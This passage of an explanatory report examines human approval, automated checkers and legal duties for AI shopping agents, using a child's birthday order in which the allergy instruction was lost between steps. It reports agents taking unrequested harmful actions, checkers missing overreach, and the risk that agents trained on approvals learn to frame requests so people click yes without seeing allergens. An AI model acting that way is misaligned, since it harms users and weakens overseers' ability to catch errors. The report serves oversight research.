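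Wu and colleagues also noticed that the last step of their feedback chain did not receive the original feedback, and warned that such losses could distort a task. Even a user who can see every step has to remember the original feedback to notice that it is missing.

### Approval controls in agent projects

Most developers of agents build in some form of approval. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 131 of them, the model could choose an action that reached a running process on the computer, for example by executing a command. Of those 131 projects, 123 had approval or authorisation controls.

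The category behind that 94% figure includes software checks, such as requiring a valid access token, so some of the 123 projects may never ask a person for approval. The researchers recorded whether a control existed but did not test whether it worked.

Many projects offer several ways to trigger the same action, and Dai and colleagues found that developers did not always protect them equally. An agent might ask before running a command in its chat window but run the same command without asking in an automatic mode. The party app would have a similar flaw if it asked for confirmation on its basket page but not when the parent reorders by voice.

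### How often people say yes

The most detailed data on approvals come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. By default, it originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

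People who accept most requests aren't necessarily careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive person will accept 97. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what the testers thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

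Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an agent that is more useful when people can let it run unsupervised.

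Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose different settings for different kinds of work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of requests for a single action. A plan contains more to disagree with, so closer attention doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason to show the parent one complete basket rather than ask them to approve a search, a product and a quantity separately.

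Many people turn the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. The study notes that some of the increase may come from people changing the default to suit their preferences as they learn the product.

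The experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. The experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. That can be sensible during a long programming session, but a payment may take only a second, which leaves a shopper little time to interrupt.

### Why supervising an agent can get harder

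According to Mitchell and colleagues, supervising agents can weaken the skills that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as automation takes over more of the work, operators get less practice and are poorly prepared for the rare moments when it fails.

In newer research, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Early evidence from brain recordings also suggests that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions.

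Much of the evidence behind this position paper comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own accounts. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions when a plan is already running. The difference is real, but their argument applies better to someone who approves purchases all day than to a parent who orders one birthday table a year. The parent also has no special skill to lose, since reading the word "almond" doesn't require one.

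They also describe a risk that could affect occasional users. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to present requests in ways that people accept quickly. A shopping agent could learn that people approve "16 iced cupcakes, £74" faster than the same line with a list of allergens. Customers would then appear more satisfied in the record, even though they had less information.

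To keep people attentive, Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions into one review and requiring an explicit check before any consequential action. They also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's. The parent had already done this by writing "no nuts", so the app only needed to show those words beside the basket. Another suggestion is to plant known errors to test whether reviewers notice them. A company's purchasing department could do this, but a family shopping app would have to reliably remove the false item before it paid.

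### A thousand approvals

Visa expects shoppers to follow a similar path to Claude Code's users. Jack Forestell, the company's chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet (2026) in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* that he expected most agents to ask for approval at first. After a thousand such purchases, he suggested, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

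A thousand good purchases would be some evidence that the agent is reliable. Suppose each order has the same independent risk of being wrong, and the shopper has properly checked all thousand and found no mistakes. If the risk were 0.3% per order, the chance of a thousand correct orders would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shopper could therefore be fairly confident that the true risk was below 0.3%.

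But a shopper who, like Anthropic's testers, noticed only 13.6% of the bad orders would have the same chance of seeing no mistakes even if each order had about a 2.2% risk of being bad. Shoppers may notice more than that, because many mistakes become obvious on delivery. The calculation also assumes that the next order resembles the earlier ones, so a thousand orders of nappies and kitchen roll are poor evidence of whether an agent can choose safe food for a child with an allergy.

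Forestell said that Visa would handle disputes by asking, as usual, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a new possibility, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". The birthday order is a good example. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* lists who bears the loss in such cases among the questions that Visa and OpenAI had not resolved.

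### What shoppers say they will delegate

*Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports a November survey by Signicat, a digital identity company. In the survey, 65% of respondents welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information and filling in forms, but 69% were uncomfortable letting AI make purchases for them.

商傳媒's *歐洲最新調查* (2026), a report from Taiwan, describes a survey of 4,050 adults in nine European countries who had applied for a financial product in the past year. Only 19% would trust AI with a low-value transaction, and 8% with a high-value one. Among respondents, 39% required final approval of the payment, and 32% wanted to be able to interrupt or overrule the AI.

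When the consultancy Accenture asked people what they would delegate to an AI agent, 32% said they would let it choose within limits such as a budget or preferred brands if they could approve the purchase before payment. Only 9% would let it complete purchases without their final approval (Blockport, *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases*). General trust is evidently a poor guide to what people would let an agent buy, since *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) says the same research found that 74% trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend.

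The wording of a question also affects the answer. In a Visa survey, 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments, but 61% said they would trust Visa to manage purchases by agents (Bacudo, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*, 2026). In an Australian survey by PayPal and the company Commerce, 63% were interested in trying an AI shopping tool, but only 4% wanted AI help at checkout (AdNews, *Australian shoppers want agentic AI*, 2026). Some of the other 96% may not want help because they already find checkout easy.

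*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that half of 2,026 US adults were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested. Discomfort was more common among Boomers (65%) than Millennials (34%).

The companies behind these surveys sell payments, identity checks or related services. People's answers may also change with experience. Claude Code's users, for example, became more willing to approve actions automatically the longer they used it. The surveys are good evidence that most shoppers want a final say now, but weaker evidence that they will still use it after a hundred orders.

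### Consent to limits and consent to a result

Some people in the payments industry see limits as the natural replacement for approval. Wagman objected that approving every purchase reduces an agent to a faster checkout button. In Ecommpay's *Agentic commerce and consumer trust*, Daniel Kornitzer, chief executive of the payments company Ebanx, compares an agent's authority to a power of attorney. The user decides what the agent may do, for what purposes and up to what amount.

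Users can't see details that the app has left off an approval screen, and they may stop reading after a long series of unnecessary questions. Limits still apply when the user is tired, and a payment system will enforce an £80 limit as strictly on the thousandth order as on the first.

The opposing argument is that someone who agrees to limits hasn't agreed to everything within them. The parent agreed to party food without nuts, not to anything under £80. Kornitzer's comparison shows the difference, because a human representative who knew about the allergy could refuse the cupcakes even if the document didn't mention the allergy.

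One way to decide whether a purchase needs human approval is to imagine the worst order its limits would allow. For a particular brand of kitchen roll at under £5, that might be a packet the family didn't need yet, and few people would want to approve it every time. For "party food under £80", it could be food that puts a child with an allergy in hospital. Limits are enough when the user would accept any order they allow, as is the case for many repeat purchases. The party food order would need either an enforceable allergy limit or a person to check the basket before the order is placed.

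### Asking only when the risk is high

A compromise is to let routine purchases through and ask the user when an order is expensive, hard to undo or uncertain. Each of these conditions would apply differently to the birthday order.

A cost trigger set at £50 would make the agent ask before spending £74, while one set at £100 would not. Neither threshold has anything to do with the allergy, since a £4 box of almond biscuits would be just as dangerous.

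Irreversibility is a better guide, but the developer has to decide what counts as irreversible. If the rule covers only money, the agent could place a refundable order without asking. If it covers possible harm, the agent might have to ask the parent every time it buys food, even a sandwich.

An uncertainty trigger could make the app ask whether there were 15 or 16 cupcakes but not whether they contained nuts, which matters more. If the agent also had the parent's original message, it could recognise that the ingredients were unknown and ask about them.

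Claude Code's auto mode is an example of risk-based review, although a model does most of the checking. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no approval, partly because users can review those edits later. Most of the riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a checking model. If that model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

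In Anthropic's tests of this checker, asking less often meant missing more cases in which an agent had gone too far. A quick first filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, or about 850 out of 10,000, and missed 6.6% of the known cases. Adding a slower second check reduced the unnecessary stops to about 40 out of 10,000 but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. There were only 52 known cases, so the miss rates are uncertain.

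In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checker treated agreement to that task as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse from the agent can't influence its result. A similar checker in the party app could compare "No nuts" with `add_to_basket(item="iced cupcake", quantity=16)`. It couldn't determine whether the cupcakes contained almonds, because it doesn't read tool replies, but it could detect that the call didn't address the allergy.

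The party app's checker would need the parent's actual message to do this. Anthropic found that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's checker treats the instructions as a user's request, so everything appears authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when it is delegated. If the party app's checker mistook the list for the parent's request, the order for 16 iced cupcakes would match it perfectly.

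Even a good trigger helps only if the person then notices the problem. If a trigger flagged 83% of bad orders and the shopper spotted 17% of those, together they would stop about 14%. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from separate tests of programming agents, but it shows why the wording of the question matters. If the agent asks "Approve 16 iced cupcakes for £74?", the parent has to remember the allergy and wonder about the ingredients. The agent could instead state the problem in a question that takes only a few seconds longer to read: "You asked for no nuts, but the bakery lists no allergens for these cupcakes. Order anyway?"

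## What the law requires to be disclosed, recorded and supervised

The birthday order took place in Britain, so the European Union's AI Act would not normally apply to it. The Act does cover companies based elsewhere that offer an AI system in the EU. To see what the Act would require, suppose a family in Dublin sends the same request to the same app, with a local bakery and a budget in euros.

The Act places most of the relevant duties on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and offers it under its own name. In this case the provider is the party app's developer, even if it rents every model in the chain. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The parent has no deployer duties because the Act exempts purely personal use.

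### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this requirement. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

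A provider can skip the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and would not let a provider rely on it for an app open to the general public, which includes children and people who know little about AI. The party app would therefore need a notice. A line beside the message box reading "You are interacting with an AI system" would be enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions would not, nor would "Services on this website use AI", which is too general.

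One notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects agents to identify themselves again to the person instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation, and when they rely on the output of other AI systems. At step 4 of the birthday order, the agent bought what the vision model had listed, so it should have reminded the parent that an AI agent was acting for them. The reminder wouldn't have to include the list, though, and the parent already knew they were using AI.

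### When a shop's customer is an agent

Whether the bakery must also be told depends on how the agent places the order. If the agent telephones, it is dealing directly with a person and, according to the European Commission, should disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. The same applies if it writes to a member of staff who can reply. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will deal with a person, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

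The birthday agent sent its order to the bakery's software. The guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems if their output isn't meant to reach a person, and an ordinary ordering system isn't a person. A baker might later read "16 iced cupcakes" on a printed ticket, but that probably doesn't count, because the Commission requires a direct, two-way exchange and the baker can't reply to a ticket.

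The duty thus applies only to the phone call, in which the baker could have asked about allergies anyway. Nobody could have asked during the silent order. Even on the phone, the agent would have to name the parent but not repeat the parent's instructions.

The duty to name the person behind the agent may also be open to challenge, because Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission added the naming duty by interpretation. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold signed proof of an agent's identity and authority, which a shop could check more easily than a spoken claim.

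### Marking the picture

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to check for the mark. Providers can use watermarks, signed records in the file or other methods, as long as the marking is effective, reliable and robust, and works with other companies' tools as far as is technically feasible.

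The parent saw the picture of the table, so the app's developer must make sure the picture carries a mark. The developer may rely on the image-model provider's marking but must be able to show that this marking meets the requirements. The image-model provider has the same duty if it sells a finished generator under its own name. A company that supplies only a model does not have this duty, although the Commission encourages it to build marking in.

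The guidelines exclude output that passes only between machines and that no person sees, so the picture would not have needed a mark if the app had sent it straight to the vision model without showing it to anyone. The same exclusion covers the rewritten description from step 1 and the list from step 3, which may also be exempt because it is so short. The agent's order in step 4 is a web request, which the guidelines treat as an action rather than content.

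The app's closing message, "Your party food is on its way. Total £74", is harder to classify. A text model wrote it and a person read it. The guidelines exempt short outputs such as single words and image captions, but they don't give a maximum length.

These exclusions make sense for a rule against deception, since people can't be deceived by a list they never see. But they remove the duty at the hand-offs where the app lost the allergy information. The Commission also says providers do not have to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed. Shops and platforms that receive a marked picture are only "strongly encouraged" to preserve the mark.

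### The code of practice and the fines

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how companies can meet the marking duty and a related duty to label deepfakes. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Regulators will check whether companies that signed the code follow it. Other companies have to explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, so signing it would settle little about how the birthday agent should behave.

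A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a party app with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Anyone can complain to the responsible authority, but a fine would not compensate the family.

Different regulators could also supervise different systems in the same chain. The EU's AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both. It would therefore supervise a large AI company's own shopping agent, while a national authority would usually supervise a small app built on models rented from other companies.

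### Why the rules on logs and oversight do not apply

The Act's rules on recording and supervision apply only to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, overrule its output and stop it.

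An AI system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is being used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Ordering cupcakes isn't among them. But if the agent had paid in instalments and a lender had used AI to assess the parent's creditworthiness, probably only that step would have been high-risk.

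The other way is for the AI to be one of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent safety assessment. Food isn't on that list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so a system meant solely for assistance, automation or convenience has none. According to White & Case, a system that only assists users is not automatically a safety component if its failure would create no health or safety risk. A shopping agent's mistake can create such a risk, as in the almond example, but the party app falls outside this category because it isn't part of a regulated product.

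That regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, also moved several dates.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking content, for systems marketed from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking content, for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Logs and oversight, for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
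| Logs and oversight, for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty now covers both old and new systems, but a recruiter's high-risk system does not yet have to keep the logs described in Article 12. Once it does, those logs may still not provide a complete trace. Article 12 requires records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't expressly require a developer to save the exact input to every step.

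Data protection law offers the parent a partial substitute. In the EU and the UK, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company must normally answer within a month. The parent could ask the app for the original message and the bakery for the order, then compare them. This right covers only what each company has kept, and the parent would have to know which companies to ask.

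### Whether the order is binding

The parent may also want to know who has to pay for the cupcakes. An order isn't invalid just because software placed it. In the US, almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but that doesn't make it a legal agent with duties of its own.

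The 1999 Act lets people undo certain mistakes. For example, someone who types the wrong quantity into a shop's automated system may be able to cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct it. That rule fits the birthday order badly, because software acting for the parent, rather than the parent, made the mistake in dealing with the bakery.

A model law on automated contracting, adopted by the UN's trade law commission in 2024, generally attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it. Under an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A bakery probably couldn't rely on an unexpected order for 16,000 cupcakes, but it could rely on one for 16, because it would have had no reason to suspect anything. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

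Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge matters when programs trade without human involvement. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), software had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew and upheld the trades. That test works for software that follows fixed rules, but a developer who builds a shopping agent on a language model can't know in advance which products it will pick.

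Under British consumer law, the outcome of a claim against the bakery could depend on the missing words. Goods must be fit for any particular purpose that the customer has made known to the seller, and nobody had told the bakery that the cupcakes were for a child with an allergy. Customers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not if the goods spoil quickly.

In the UK and the EU, food law requires a business that sells food online to make information about allergens, including almonds, available before the customer completes the purchase. The parent has a strong complaint if the bakery didn't list the almonds, but the bakery has probably complied if it listed them on a page that the agent never opened. The rule is based on the assumption that someone on the customer's side will read the information.

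The parent's better claim is then against the business that runs the app. In Britain, a business that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't remove that duty in its terms. Losing the information about a customer's allergy between two steps looks like a clear breach of that duty, at least if the parent had a contract with the business.

### Disputing the card payment

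Banks in the UK and EU must generally refund payments that the customer did not authorise. The parent told the app to order food for under £80, so the bank would probably treat the £74 payment as authorised. Luitel's shirt buyer, who had written "do not buy it", has a stronger case for a refund. US debit card rules generally don't protect customers from payments by a person to whom they gave access to the account, and lawyers could argue about whether an AI agent, or the company behind it, is such a person.

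Payment rules in the UK and EU also normally require a security check, such as a fingerprint or a code, for online card payments. This is the nearest thing in current law to a duty to ask the parent. However, the rules exempt payments that the bank considers low-risk and some that a business collects under an earlier agreement. The check confirms who is paying and how much, but does not cover ingredients.

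Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes British credit card companies share liability for a seller's breach of contract, but only for items that cost more than £100. The cupcakes cost too little to qualify. The parent could still ask for a chargeback under the card network's rules, but the bakery could reply that it had delivered what the agent ordered.

### If the child is injured

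The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would matter more if a child in Dublin ate a cupcake and needed hospital treatment. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the law is still based on the 1985 one.

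An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but the family couldn't use it to recover the price of the cupcakes.

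The almond cupcakes are probably not defective if the bakery declared the almonds, so the claim would be against the app's developer. The developer might argue that its app only passed on poor information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. That defence looks weak for an agent that placed the order itself, but no court has yet ruled on such a case under the new directive. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, but the image generator and the vision model in this chain didn't contribute to the allergic reaction.

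The directive also helps people who can't find out how a product works. If the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, particularly because of its technical complexity, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the developer proves otherwise.

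Those rules suit some failures in a chain better than others. Suppose an app gives a vision model a photograph of an ingredients label, and the model leaves out the almonds. If nobody can explain why, the presumption could decide the case. The failure in the birthday order is simple to explain, and the family mainly needs two records: the message that mentions the allergy and the list that omits it.

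The directive doesn't require the developer to have kept those records. A court can order a company to disclose and organise the records it has, but can't recover a list the app never stored. The disclosure rule applies to the companies in the lawsuit. If a company the family hadn't sued held the missing record, access would depend on national court procedure.

### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

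In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S. 5051, which would regulate shopping agents more directly. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the same day and has apparently not moved since.

The bill would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", software they expressly permit to act for them in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Platforms would have to provide a separate means of access for these agents instead of leaving them to operate the user's browser (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Companies offering the agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules.

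A U.S. Senate discussion draft from June fits the birthday order better than anything in Article 50. It would prohibit an agent from acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or in a way that causes foreseeable harm. Buying almond cupcakes for someone who wrote "no nuts" would seem to breach both requirements, regardless of which step dropped the instruction. The company couldn't use its terms of service to avoid these duties.

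The draft defines a custodial user agent as one that deals with a large platform, meaning a platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. An agent that orders directly from a local bakery would not meet this definition, but it might if it placed the same order through a national delivery app.

The agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. For the birthday order, the records would include the search, the basket and the payment. They might not include the rewritten description or the list, because it is unclear whether producing text for another model counts as an action taken for the user. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties. Version 0.2 of AP2 has no standard way to handle this hand-off.

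The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, 180 days to identify open technical standards or write model ones. The standards would cover proof of limited, revocable permission, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate withdrawal of permission, and auditable records.

Luitel criticises the bill in Fortune for not expressly requiring evidence that links the companies' records, from the user's request to the final result. Luitel had met a similar problem in research on data breaches, where an organisation's history broke into fragments if its identifying number changed between records. The record of an agent's purchase could fragment in the same way if the shop and the payment company used different identifiers for the same customer.

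The criticism is fair, though NIST could choose standards that do link the records. Luitel wants signed limits for each task, and also wants companies to connect their records of the transaction and check each action beforehand. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the June draft depends on technical conditions that don't exist yet, including ways to protect privacy and security.

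Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and agent companies should share the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The firm's example is an instruction to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive room than the user expected.

### Guidance in the UK and Singapore

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In March 2026, its consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. A business is responsible if its agent breaks the law. According to Digital Watch's *UK's CMA sets AI consumer law guidance*, this applies even if another company supplied the agent. The party app's developer therefore could not avoid responsibility by referring the parent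 to the maker of the app's text model.

RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* describes the guidance as non-binding but a useful indication of what the CMA will expect when enforcing the law. Under the guidance, businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with AI, train and test their agents, monitor them and fix problems quickly. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

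The guidance is less helpful on agents that consumers themselves use to shop. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* describes separate research by the regulator on these agents, including what happens if one makes a mistake or puts commercial incentives ahead of the consumer. The research is exploratory and creates no duties.

Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to decide at which points a person must approve an action. It also recommends technical controls throughout the agent's life and clear information for users. The party app's developer is not obliged to follow the framework, but doing so would have meant considering whether buying food for children needed approval.

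### The duties at each step

The table assumes that the party app operates in the EU, except in the row on the US bill. "Gap" marks a step that the duty does not cover.

| Duty | Step 1: description | Step 2: picture | Step 3: list | Step 4: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes, in the chat with the parent | Covered by the notice in the chat | Gap: no person takes part | Parent: yes. Bakery: only if the agent deals with a person; otherwise a gap |
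| Mark generated content | Gap: only a model reads it | Yes, because the parent sees it | Gap: only a model reads it | Gap for the order; unclear for the closing message |
| Keep automatic logs | Gap: not high-risk | Gap: not high-risk | Gap: not high-risk | Gap: not high-risk |
| Design for human oversight | Gap: not high-risk | Gap: not high-risk | Gap: not high-risk | Gap: not high-risk, though payment rules may require a security check |
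| Make allergen information available | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, for the bakery. Gap: no specific duty to make the agent read it |
| Disclose evidence after an injury, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Only if the app stored it | Only if the app stored it | Only if the app stored it | Only from companies in the lawsuit |
| Keep records for the user (US bill, not law) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the agent uses a large platform. Gap: no express duty to link companies' records |
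| Pass the user's conditions to the next step | Gap: no specific duty | Gap: no specific duty | Gap: no specific duty | Gap: no specific duty |
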